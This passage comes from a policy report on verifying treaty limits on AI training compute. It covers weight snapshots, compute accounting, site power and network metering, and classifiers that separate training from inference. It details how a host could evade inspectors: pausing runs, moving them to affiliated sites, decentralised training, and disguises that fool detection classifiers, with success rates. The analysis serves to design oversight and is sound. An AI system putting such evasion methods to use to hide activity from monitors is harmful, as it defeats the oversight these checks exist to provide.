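In the opening case, half the chips have been training for 21 days. At the rate Shavit uses as an example, one snapshot every ten days, each chip in the run has an 88 percent chance of holding at least one snapshot. A chip picked at random from the whole site therefore has a 44 percent chance. Inspectors who checked five randomly chosen chips would have a 94 percent chance of finding evidence of the run, and pausing the run on Monday would not change that.

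At an inference-only site, every snapshot should match a finished model that the host has declared. Shavit suggests that inspectors could use snapshots to check inference in much the same way as they check training.

Searching the whole world takes more work. Shavit considered a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP hidden somewhere among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90 percent chance of catching it within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the IAEA had in 2021.

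#### Ways to cheat the scheme

Shavit presents the scheme as a set of open problems and identifies several ways to beat it. In one, which closely resembles pausing for a visit, the host runs its chips all year with firmware that takes no snapshots, then installs the required version shortly before the inspection. To prevent this, each chip could send a signed report when it installs the required firmware, so that inspectors know the installation date.

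Forged transcripts are a harder problem. Other researchers have already beaten early versions of the test that repeats stretches of training. The host could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that inspectors can reproduce from a short code. Developers could also be required to log a hash of their settings and data before training starts, when they cannot know which weights a later snapshot will capture. Logging data in advance does not work well for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own data during training. This is a serious gap because developers now use reinforcement learning heavily.

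*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes saving checkpoints and repeating parts of the training as expensive for both the developer and the inspector. It also finds that existing methods suit particular kinds of training and are hard to adapt to others.

### Compute accounting

With compute accounting, inspectors check whether the chip-hours not used by verified jobs would be enough for a violation. In the version Scher and Thiergart describe, the operator keeps a registry of its jobs. Inspectors confirm some of them by repeating small parts on a trusted cluster, and others from measurements such as power use. Chips without power count as idle.

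Suppose inspectors audit a 30-day period at the site in the opening case. The host paused the training run for the three days around the visit, and all 20,000 chips were busy throughout.

| What the chips did | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Inference on 10,000 chips all month | 7.20 million |
| Inference on the other 10,000 for 6 days before the run | 1.44 million |
| Prohibited training on those 10,000 for 21 days | 5.04 million |
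| Inference on those 10,000 during the 3-day pause | 0.72 million |
| Total | 14.40 million |

The host can honestly account for 9.36 million chip-hours, which leaves 35 percent of the total unexplained. The pause added only about 8 percent to the permitted work. To explain the rest, the host would have to invent jobs totaling five million chip-hours of inference and hope that the inspectors did not check any of them.

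Avellar gives a formula for cloud companies to estimate how much computation a customer has used. They multiply a chip's peak speed by its utilization, the number of active seconds and the number of chips. For the hidden run, this gives 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 1.8 million × 10,000, or about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An unexplained gap of five million chip-hours in one month is clearly too large at an inference-only site. If the agreement instead allowed training runs up to 10²⁵ FLOP, a violation would take about 6.9 million chip-hours, so that gap would not prove one. But a host that left two million chip-hours unexplained every month would have enough for a violation after four months. Inspectors therefore have to add up the gaps over time and across sites.

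#### Hiding work inside a declared job

Where some training is legal, a host could exaggerate how much computation its legal jobs needed. Chips often repeat calculations during training because this takes less memory than storing the results. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP because of this repetition. A dishonest operator could claim the same amount of repetition without doing it and use the extra 0.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for something else.

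Baker and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this:

- Inspectors credit each job only with the chip-hours it would need if it ran efficiently.
- They estimate the total number of operations from power use and cap how much repetition an operator may claim.
- They check that each chip's pattern of power use or data traffic fits a job they have verified.

Under the efficiency rule, an honest operator with slow code could look guilty. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 6.9 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilization and 9.3 million at 30 percent. If inspectors allow only the lower figure, a slow but honest operator has to explain the extra 2.4 million chip-hours. Allowing the higher figure would let an efficient operator hide 2.4 million chip-hours of other work. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help operators make their code more efficient, perhaps with compensation.

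### Electricity and network records

Compute accounting requires knowing how long the chips were active, which an electricity meter can measure without reading any code. In racks like Nvidia's Grace Blackwell, 10,000 chips draw about 17 megawatts at full load. If a host stops the run for a visit and leaves the chips idle, the meter will also show a large drop in power use that starts before the inspectors arrive and ends after they leave.

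The meter has to run continuously or take readings at random times, because a host could prepare for predictable readings just as it could for an announced visit. Baker and colleagues point out that measurements have to be frequent enough that the host can't slow the chips down before each one.

A host could say that the drop was due to maintenance, which is a reasonable explanation for one visit but less so for several. Suppose maintenance causes a similar drop on 10 percent of days. If inspectors choose their dates at random, the chance that four visits all coincide with such drops is only 1 in 10,000. Real maintenance also leaves work orders, used parts and technicians who remember doing it.

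The host could also say that customers were making fewer requests. Inspectors can check this against network traffic and billing records, which should show the same fall if the claim is true. Demand for inference tends to rise and fall with the time of day, so a sudden drop on the morning of a visit would look odd.

Repeated coincidences of this kind would show that the host reacts to visits, but not what it is hiding, as with Iraq's emptied rooms. An agreement could reduce this ambiguity by requiring the host to keep its jobs running once it learns of a visit and to log the reason for any long stop.

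A careful host would avoid the drop by running inference on the chips throughout the pause. Power use might still change. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), inference draws less power on average than training, and a meter on the site's supply can often detect the regular rhythm of a training run. But the host could run extra calculations to keep total power use steady. Wasil and colleagues also caution that rough energy measurements may reveal only large violations.

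Network records make this harder to fake. Inference for customers needs a steady flow of requests and answers, while a training run can go for weeks with little outside traffic once its data is on site. If the host switches 10,000 chips from secret training to real customers for three days, traffic should jump. If traffic was already high before the visit, someone may have been sending the site fake requests.

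*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that taps every data cable between a cluster and the outside world and records hashes of everything that passes. An auditor could later pick a hash from any day and require the host to send the original data to a secure facility for checking. The host would have to keep the data without knowing which part the auditor will ask for, much as a fuel factory does under the mailbox system.

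The proposal also aims to stop a host from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. A host that hid a training run by pausing it would still need to get the finished model out of the building, unless it meant to use it there. The model would fit on a few disk drives, so inspectors would need to control what people carry out as well as what is sent over the network.

### What each record needs, and what exists in 2026

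| Record | What makes it trustworthy | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots | Random timing, firmware the owner cannot replace, protected storage for hashes, and checks for tampering | Many chips have some of the security features, but none on sale appears to take these snapshots |
| Training transcripts | A trusted cluster, and tests that forgeries cannot pass | Developers already save checkpoints, but researchers have beaten early tests |
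| Job registry | Entries made before the host knows which ones inspectors will check, and a way to confirm them | Cloud companies already keep allocation logs and bills |
| Electricity readings | Sealed meters on every supply, including backup generators | Suitable meters are common, but the host usually controls them |
| Network hashes | Taps on every outside cable, and storage of the original data | The parts exist, but the proposed device is still a design |

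Security features already on chips include secure boot, which lets a chip start only with software that carries an approved signature, and Confidential Computing, which protects data during use and can prove which software is running. Baker and colleagues note that some versions are already common because customers want them for ordinary cybersecurity. But a state that owns the chips can open them and attack them in its own laboratory, and it may also control the company that made them. To detect tampering by the owner, Shavit proposes physically inspecting chips for damage, which requires inspectors to enter the building again.

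Electricity meters are much simpler. Inspectors could attach one to the power unit that feeds each server, seal it and watch it with a camera. Baker and colleagues warn about hidden cables and unmetered generators, and suggest checking the readings against the building's cooling equipment and heat output. Inspectors could read the meters on site under the host's supervision, so no data would have to leave the site over a network.

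In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that job registries could be ready in under a year, while the ability to repeat parts of jobs on a trusted cluster would take one to five years to develop. An agreement in the near future would therefore probably start with meters and registries. At the site in the opening case, the meters would show 10,000 chips drawing full power for three weeks before the visit, and the registry would show whatever the host had entered. Pausing the run for Thursday would no longer help much, because the host would still need a believable account of those three weeks.

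## Shifting work to affiliated sites

Meters and job registries cover only the buildings where inspectors have set them up, so a host can keep a training run out of the records by doing it somewhere else. An affiliated site is a data center that the host can use but a given inspection does not cover. It may belong to a subsidiary, a contractor, an allied state or a cloud provider.

What inspectors can do depends on the site's status under the agreement:

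- Another declared site is open to inspectors and may already have meters, but this week they are visiting a different building.
- A site below the reporting threshold is too small for the host to have to declare it. Leaving it off the list breaks no rule, and inspectors have no routine right to enter.
- An undeclared site is one that the host should have reported. Its existence is a violation, but inspectors have to find it first.

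### Copying a run to another site

In the opening case, the host would need less than three of its 72 hours to copy the run's 12-terabyte checkpoint to another city over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. The host can copy the software and the training data well beforehand.

Finding 10,000 free chips is harder because few partners leave that many idle. Instead, the two sites could swap work, with the partner taking over the training and the inspected site serving the partner's customers. Inspectors would then see inference for real customers, which is more convincing than the fake requests a host might need during a pause.

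Moving the run to an affiliated site at the last minute leaves the same three weeks of unexplained work on the meters as pausing it would. A host that plans ahead would use affiliated sites from the start, perhaps splitting the run among several so that none holds much of the evidence.

### Training one model at several sites

In ordinary training, chips exchange results at every step, which requires very fast links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that training a model with 671 billion weights this way over home connections, which upload about 60 megabits per second, would take 5,000 years.

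Newer methods cut the traffic by letting each site work alone for a while:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on different data for *H* steps, typically dozens or more.
3. The sites send each other the changes to their weights, in compressed form.
4. Every site applies the average change and starts the next round.

With *R* sites, shared starting weights θ, and weights θᵣ at site *r* after *H* steps, the update is

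> new θ = θ − α × (1/R) × Σ(θ − θᵣ)

If α is 1, the new weights are the average of the sites' weights. Exchanging results every *H* steps cuts the traffic by a factor of *H*, before any compression. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the model learns somewhat less from the same amount of computation.

In this basic form, every site has to wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a Google system that removes the wait. A coordinating program collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready, as long as enough groups report. If one group stops, the others continue, and the stopped group catches up when it returns. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent breakdowns, a system with a single group was training 42 percent of the time, while at least part of a system with eight groups was training 99 percent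 of the time. Google's real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips and produced models about as good as those from ordinary training.

A host could use such a system to withdraw a whole site, rather than a single hall, from the run during a visit. If a run is spread evenly over four sites and one switches to permitted work for a three-day visit, the run loses less than a day of progress.

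### How large such runs have been

| Run | Weights | Where it ran | Training compute | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 servers with 112 chips, over the internet | About 6 × 10²² FLOP | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants with at least 8 chips each, over the internet | About 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Computing 94.5% of the time |
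| Nemotron-4 340B | 340 billion | Two data centers about 1,000 km apart, with about 3,000 chips in total | Not stated | Over 96% of single-site speed |

The Covenant-72B training run is the best evidence that models can be trained over ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results. In the INTELLECT-1 run, each exchange took 8.3 minutes for a model a seventh of the size. At least 70 participants joined the Covenant-72B run at some point, and many left before the end.

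The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, against 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained in a conventional data center on almost twice as much text. The finished model did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. The comparison is loose because the two models used different data and Llama 2 was already old by then. Still, it suggests that the distance between sites reduced quality only slightly at this scale, about a twentieth of 10²⁵ FLOP.

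The training of Nemotron-4 340B is closer to what a state or a large company would do. NVIDIA trained the model at one site and then at two, and using two sites slowed training by less than 4 percent. Two is a small number, but a host that needs only 10,000 chips may not need many more sites.

The evidence on larger runs spread over many small sites comes from simulation. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) modeled a developer who limits each site to the computing power of 16 H100s, connects the sites at 100 megabits per second and trains for up to two years. In the simulation, reaching the equivalent of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 34 sites and about $31 million of hardware, and the chips do about 2.7 times as much computation as a single cluster would need. Because each site can hold only a fairly small model, the quality only matches that of a well-proportioned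 run of 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP takes 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. That estimate is much less certain, because Rahman fitted the simulation to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolated to as many as 250 times that number. At 10²⁵ FLOP, small sites with ordinary connections cost about three times as much as a single cluster. That would deter most businesses, but it is far below Scher and Thiergart's hundredfold standard.

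### Parallels from export controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Some ways around those rules resemble the use of affiliated sites, although no treaty on training is involved.

*Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*, from Tom's Hardware, summarizes a Wall Street Journal report of one such case. Four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each carrying 15 hard drives, with 80 terabytes of data on each drive. Their company rented 300 Nvidia servers in Malaysia to train a model. The engineers carried the data by plane because sending it online would have been slow and might have attracted attention. The full 4.8 petabytes would take about 44 days to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

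The Chinese company had trained a model at the same Malaysian data center before, and its Singapore subsidiary had signed that rental agreement. When Singapore tightened its controls, the data center asked the company to register a local company in Malaysia. According to Tom's Hardware, the arrangement did not technically break American rules. An inspector searching the data center's contracts for the Chinese parent's name might instead have found a Singaporean tenant and later a Malaysian one.

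If each of the servers had eight chips as fast as an H100, together they could have reached 10²⁵ FLOP in about four months. That is slower than the run in the opening case, but a determined state could easily wait that long.

Undeclared sites need unregistered hardware, which smuggled chips could supply. Tavenner, writing for CSET, cites an unattributed estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. American indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum for the number of chips smuggled. Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have built statistical models of the total, but nobody knows what share of smuggling goes undetected. Even if the true total were 45,000, a tenth of the cited estimate, it would be enough for four runs the size of the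 one in the opening case.

### Treating linked sites as one

When every site is declared, inspectors' main mistake would be to judge each site separately. Suppose an agreement allows training up to 10²⁵ FLOP, and a host splits a larger run across four declared sites with 2,500 chips each. After 29 days, each site has about 1.7 million chip-hours that the host cannot explain. A violation takes about 6.9 million, so each site would pass if judged alone, even though the four together have about 7 million.

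Visiting all four sites at once would also leave the run no declared site to move to. Rahman recommends coordinated inspections for this reason, since a run like Google's would survive a series of single visits. But if each building counted against a quota of 18 visits a year, inspectors could sweep a four-site operator only four times and would have no visits left for most other companies.

A cheaper version would send inspectors to one randomly chosen site and require the operator to keep jobs running and preserve logs at all the others from the moment the inspection is announced. If the operator swapped work between two sites anyway, the logs at both would show a change at the same hour.

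Inspectors can combine sites only if they know which ones belong together. Each corporate group should declare every data center where any of its members owns or rents a significant number of chips, and landlords should separately declare the space they rent to those members. Inspectors could then compare the two lists, much as UNSCOM compared Iraq's statements with its foreign suppliers' records. A host that left a rented hall off its list would have to persuade the landlord to leave it off too.

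An allied state outside the agreement would have no duty to declare anything or admit inspectors. The agreement could count computation that a member rents abroad towards that member's limit, but inspectors would still have no right to enter the facility where it runs. To close that gap, countries with many AI chips would have to join.

### Reports from cloud providers

Cloud providers already see much of what their customers do. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that providers act as record keepers and verifiers for regulators, and take action against customers who break the rules.

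Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, use such records to look for runs that a customer has split across providers. They first presented the argument at a workshop in 2025. "Compute structuring" takes its name from structuring in finance, where people break a large payment into small ones to stay below a reporting limit. The method has five steps:

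1. Each provider records the total computation of every job, its speed, and the bandwidth between the servers.
2. A job that exceeds set limits on all three counts as training. If it exceeds only one or two, it counts as potential training.
3. Providers check who their customers are and share reports on large jobs, so that a regulator can collect all the flagged jobs of one customer.
4. The regulator adds up jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data.
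5. If the total computation or speed is above a limit, inspectors look into that customer.

The scheme needs little new equipment, since providers already collect most of these measurements. Seferis and Fist also point out that a customer can add fake activity to a training job but cannot remove the computation that training needs. Disguising the job therefore cannot bring it below the limits.

Training that stays above the limits can still be hard to recognize. A large inference service also uses a great deal of computation at high speed, so someone has to decide which flagged customers are training. Seferis and Fist accept many false alarms because few customers can afford work on this scale. That is reasonable for a handful of companies, but inspectors would need a way to resolve the alarms. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) write in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*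 that the defense "collapses" if customers can pass off training as something else.

Progress in distributed training has also weakened one of the argument's premises. Seferis and Fist expected parallel jobs to be detectable because they exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals, but the distributed runs they cited trained models with at most a billion weights, while Covenant-72B has 72 billion. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that INTELLECT-1's participants exchanged data only once every 38 minutes and that a developer could delay some exchanges to make the pattern harder to recognize.

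Seferis and Fist acknowledge that very small jobs are also a problem. For a reporting limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, they suggest flagging single jobs above 10²⁴. If a customer split a 10²⁶ FLOP run into more than a hundred equal pieces, each piece would fall below that threshold, and only the limits on speed and bandwidth could still catch them.

A commercial compute provider has little reason to lie to its own government for a customer. Under a treaty, however, a state that is breaking the agreement can tell its companies what to report. Providers' reports are therefore most useful when the host rents chips from providers in other countries that want the agreement to work.

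### Limits on data links

Sites that train one model together have to exchange data, so inspectors could restrict the cables between them. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising ways to tell training from inference. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other and an outside connection that can carry text for users but not the updates that joint training needs. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the operator's code.

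Rahman's simulation shows how much the speed of the connection affects the cost of training at small sites.

| Connection speed at each site | Hardware cost of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | $12.9 million |
| 100 megabits per second | $30.7 million |
| 30 megabits per second | $118.6 million |
| 10 megabits per second | $2.79 billion |

A limit of 10 megabits per second might be workable for text. If each of the 128 chips produced 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second at four bytes per token, together they would send about 4 megabits per second. Images and video would need far more bandwidth. The simulated sites also have fewer than 128 chips. Larger sites could hold bigger models and would need fewer partners, so the limit would hinder their host less than the table implies.

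Rahman rejects general speed limits because the authorities could not check every broadband customer. Monitoring internet traffic for signs of training also looks unpromising. The simulated sites need less than 40 megabits per second, below an average American household's upload speed, and their operators could encrypt the traffic, vary its timing and route it through intermediaries. Speed limits make sense only at declared sites, where inspectors can trace every cable.

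Even there, they would prevent joint training but not the transfer of a whole run. The data carried in luggage in the Malaysian case was 400 times the size of a 12-terabyte checkpoint.

### Small sites and undeclared ones

A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required operators to report a cluster only if it was capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. All 20,000 chips in the opening case would have fallen below that threshold.

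The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence would instead register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Rahman points out that 50 of Nvidia's older A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s but have three times the memory, so they can hold a larger model while staying under the limit. Adding a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s, would force the host to run about five times as many sites for the same quality and raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP model by about half.

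The main benefit of lower thresholds is legal. If the threshold is 16 chips, an unregistered room with 100 is a violation in itself, and inspectors who find it don't have to prove what the chips were doing. Inspectors still couldn't visit every site often. Splitting 10,000 H100s into groups of 16 gives 625 sites, and at 18 visits a year it would take almost 35 years to see each one once.

Challenge inspections give inspectors the right to enter a suspected site, but the suspicion has to come from purchase records, intelligence, staff or chips that stop responding to location checks. Spreading a run across hundreds of sites helps inspectors in one respect, because it takes many more buyers, installers and technicians than a single data center, and any of them might talk. Rahman adds that one discovered site can yield evidence about the others. A host that knows this will have prepared the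 other sites to cut their ties quickly, so inspectors should try to identify several sites before they enter any.

Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against companies and other private groups but weak against states, and gives challenge inspections a medium rating against both. A chip registry with location checks is the best-rated measure Rahman recommends, scoring high against private groups and medium against states. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but they make sense because a state can threaten its engineers and hide its purchases but would struggle to make chips without a factory.

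Visits to declared sites therefore work fairly well against a host that moves work among those sites, provided inspectors pool the records and can recognize training. They do very little against work moved outside the declared sites. If a state owned a million AI chips and declared 95 percent of them, perfect inspections of every declared site would still leave 50,000 chips unexamined, enough for five runs the size of the one in the opening case. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, the largest runs could become hard to detect by physical means within a decade.

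## Relabeling training as inference

If the host in the opening case keeps labeling its training run as inference, it has nothing more to prepare before an inspection. The same chips can run both training and inference, so meters would show nothing unusual, and the job registry would have an entry for every chip-hour.

Those entries prove little, because the operator chooses the name of each job, runs the software that assigns chips to it and writes the log of what it did. If the operator had to file its entries every day, as under the IAEA's mailbox system, it could not change them later. It could still file the same false account every day, so inspectors need evidence from the computation itself.

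### How the two jobs differ

Both jobs start with a forward pass, in which the chips run text through the model and predict what comes next. Inference stops there. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and an optimizer update, which makes the changes. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so for a model with *N* weights and a text of *T* tokens

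> inference ≈ 2 × N × T operations
>
> training ≈ 6 × N × T operations

Training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same text. Inspectors could use this difference to tell training from inference if they knew how much text the chips had processed, but the operator supplies that figure and could triple it to hide training.

How hard a chip is working is also a poor guide to whether it is training. A chip generating an answer spends much of its time waiting for memory, but one processing a long prompt handles many tokens at once and works about as hard as one in training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 deliberately difficult non-training setups on an H100 and measured the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic. In 101 of them (35 percent), the ratio was in the range typical of training.

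Patterns over time are more useful. The optimizer update is brief and depends mostly on memory, so a chip's power use dips during the update. When thousands of chips train together, they compute and then exchange results about once a second, and the whole site's power use rises and falls with each cycle.

### When an honest label is unclear

Reinforcement learning uses inference as part of training. The model runs inference to write many answers to a problem, a program grades them, and the developer uses the grades to update the weights.

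Suppose a reinforcement learning run uses 8,000 chips to write answers and 2,000 to update the weights. A perfect workload classifier would report inference on the 8,000 chips. If those chips were at one site and the other 2,000 at another, the host could truthfully say that no chip at the first site updated the weights. Yet most of the training run's work would have happened there.

Scher and Thiergart describe a similar problem with synthetic data, which one model generates to train another. Generating this data could come to use most of the computation in training, leaving only a small share for weight updates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules. It finds no comprehensive framework yet for governing the computation used in inference.

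An agreement could deal with part of this by counting inference towards a training run whenever its output goes into that run. Inspectors would then need to know where the output went, which they cannot learn from a chip's power use.

### Three classifiers from 2026

Three studies published between June and October 2026 tested whether a program can recognize training from physical signals. They measured these signals at different places.

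| Where the readings come from | Who controls the readings | Readings per second | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters built into the chip | The operator, unless the hardware prevents tampering | 1 | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models |
| A probe clamped around one chip's power cables | The inspectors | 10 million | 1,610 recordings on one H200 |
| A meter on the whole site's supply | The inspectors | 20, though 2 is enough | Simulated power readings |

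#### Counters built into the chip

Rahman and Tajdari classified GPU workloads using nine counters found on every recent NVIDIA chip, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. They ran 162 different programs, including ordinary training, inference with models of up to 671 billion weights, scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining. They disguised nearly half of the 867 training runs as something else. Their classifier uses 400 decision trees, which vote on each 30-second stretch of readings, and it was right 98.2 percent of the time. It scored over 99 percent on a GPU model that was not in its training data.

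The two researchers then ran five rounds of attack and defense, much like the red-teaming that Wasil and colleagues proposed. In each round they invented new disguises, measured how well these worked, and retrained the classifier on them. This produced 20 families of disguise, including slowing the work down, imitating other programs, and mixing training with real inference. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught it every time.

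A host would use a disguise that the inspectors had not prepared for, so the more important test left one family out of the classifier's training and measured how often the classifier caught it. The average was 95.2 percent, or 92.2 percent with the attacks that Rahman and Tajdari designed using knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. The classifier caught five of the 20 families less than 90 percent of the time, and the hardest only 43 percent of the time. Some attacks designed with inside knowledge evaded the previous version up to 94 percent of the time. Inspectors would therefore have good reason to keep the current version secret and update it often.

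The classifier did better when the disguised training was spread over several chips, with detection rates of at least 99.6 percent. This is encouraging because a large run has to use many chips, but the experiments never used more than eight at once.

The greatest weakness is the source of the readings, because a host that controls the software can report false numbers or replay readings it recorded during real inference. Rahman and Tajdari say their results depend on hardware that prevents this. They also measured a desktop computer's power at the wall socket. They found that some disguises made the rest of the machine draw 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 for ordinary AI and scientific work, and that the chip's own counters did not register this extra power.

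#### A probe on the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around an H200's power cables and recorded the current for five seconds at a time, without relying on the operator's software. Their 930 recordings of undisguised work covered 17 language models, each in training and in inference, and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, and it was 97 percent accurate on models that were not in its training data.

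The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training. Nearly all the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles per second, so a cheaper, slower instrument might do almost as well. Accuracy was still about 95 percent with 38,000 readings per second instead of 10 million.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises in another 680 recordings. For each disguise, they gave the classifier examples of the other three and measured how often it detected the one it hadn't seen. It detected three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, but the remaining one only 48 to 88 percent of the time. They then added a rule that looks for the dip in current during the optimizer update, which raised detection to at least 98 percent.

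The disguise that was hardest to detect relied on fine-tuning that changes only a small part of a model. It is therefore much less useful to a host that wants to train a large new model, as in the opening case, but it would leave a serious gap in a rule that also restricted fine-tuning.

The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp give figures. A run that normally takes 29 days would take between 40 and 94 days. That would give inspectors longer to notice it, but a determined state could accept the delay.

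#### A meter for the whole site

A site with 20,000 chips might need thousands of probes, whereas one meter on the main supply would be much easier to install and guard. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues looked for the regular rhythm of training in readings from such a meter. The rhythm drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down, so a test that expects one fixed frequency soon loses it. Their method follows the drift:

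1. Cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure how far each of 23 frequencies stands out from the rest.
3. Find the path through the frames that stays on the strongest frequencies without jumping around too much.

The score of a path is

> score = (total strength along the path − total size of the jumps) / number of frames

and the program reports training if the best path scores above a threshold. Readings from inference also have a best path, but it only connects random fluctuations and scores low.

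The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Hourly totals are enough for compute accounting but not for this method.

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight kinds of disguise, and only extreme irregularity in the training schedule worked well. At its best, it hid training in 73 percent of windows. A run lasts for many windows, however, so they combined the results over a whole day. For each window, let *p* be the share of honest windows that look at least as much like training. The window then gets the value

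> e = 1 / (2√p)

and the program multiplies these values together as the day goes on. It raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window with *p* = 0.01 has a value of 5, so five such windows in a row would be enough. An honest site will rarely get there, because its ordinary windows keep pulling the product down.

Over a day, this test caught 87 percent of the training runs that used the best disguise, with false alarms at about 0.1 percent of honest sites. Watching for longer would not have caught most of the runs it missed. But in a test on a small model, training with the disguise needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same quality.

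These results are less certain than those from the two hardware studies because Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real multi-chip site. They based the training side of the simulation on published data, but built the inference side themselves and could not check it against real readings. Equipment that smooths a site's power use, which some operators may install to protect the electricity grid, could also hide the rhythm. Inspectors would then need a meter between that equipment and the chips.

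### Other work that looks like training

The whole-site study also tested five simulated loads that do not train a model. These included a scientific program with a cycle similar to training's, inference requests arriving at regular intervals, and a program that runs every step of training and then discards the new weights. All three classifiers in this test labeled each load as training in at least 97 percent of cases.

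Even a better classifier cannot distinguish two loads from their power readings if those readings are the same. An alarm shows that something with the rhythm of training was running, but an honest operator might produce that rhythm with a group of chips that only reads prompts or with a long batch of model evaluations.

### Three hundred false alarms at a time

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of honest 30-second windows as training. At a site with 10,000 chips all doing honest inference, one pass would produce about 306 false flags, and a pass every 30 seconds would produce about 880,000 a day.

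What a flag means depends on how much training is going on.

| At a site with 10,000 chips | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chips are training | 0 | 306 | 0% |
| 100 chips are training | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 5,000 chips are training | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |

The table uses the classifier's overall detection rate in the study, 98.9 percent. A large run would stand out at that rate. Even if a new disguise cut detection to 43 percent, a run on 5,000 chips would still produce over 2,000 correct flags. A run on 100 chips would be much harder to separate from the usual errors, but it would take about eight years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

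Inspectors could ignore a chip until the classifier has flagged it three times in a row. If errors were random, this would leave 10,000 × 0.0306³, or about 0.3 false flags per three passes. But many errors are probably not random. If the classifier always mistakes a particular honest program for training, it will flag the same chips every time, and the repeated flags will make the mistake look more convincing.

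For these reasons, a flag should start an inquiry but can't prove a breach. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) compares a flag to an "anomaly" in nuclear inspections, a departure from what the IAEA expected that leads it to investigate. The agreement could require the host to preserve the data for the flagged period immediately and, within a few days, explain what the chips were doing. Inspectors could compare that explanation with network traffic and re-run some of the work. A host that had deleted the data would have broken the preservation rule, whatever the chips had been doing.

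The inspectors would also have to set the threshold for a flag. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to prefer a sensitive setting and accept more false alarms, while a cloud company would want to avoid bothering its customers. Under a treaty, frequent false accusations could give a host an excuse to stop cooperating.

### Comparing chips with recordings of declared work

Inspectors could check whether a chip is doing what the operator declared, instead of trying to recognize every possible disguise. Scher and Thiergart proposed this in 2024. Inspectors would get temporary access to the operator's code, record the chips' power use or other signals while the declared work runs, and later look for anything that differs from the recordings.

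In November 2026, Kimpson tested the idea on an H200 with a probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's. The program learned only from recordings of a chip generating text, reading prompts and idling. It still flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. On the test day it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, some only five seconds long, usually within about three seconds.

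The program raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time and generated text for only 28 minutes. The program raised no alarms during those 28 minutes, but such a short test cannot rule out several alarms an hour on a busy chip. Even one alarm an hour per chip would be far too many across 10,000 chips.

The recordings themselves could also go wrong in two ways. If inspectors leave out a kind of work that the operator declared, the program keeps raising alarms whenever that work runs, which is annoying but easy to notice. If a host manages to train while the inspectors are recording, the program can come to treat training as normal. It may then miss hidden training without raising any alarms. Kimpson recommends several precautions:

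- Inspectors should watch the recordings being made and ensure that the operator cannot train during them.
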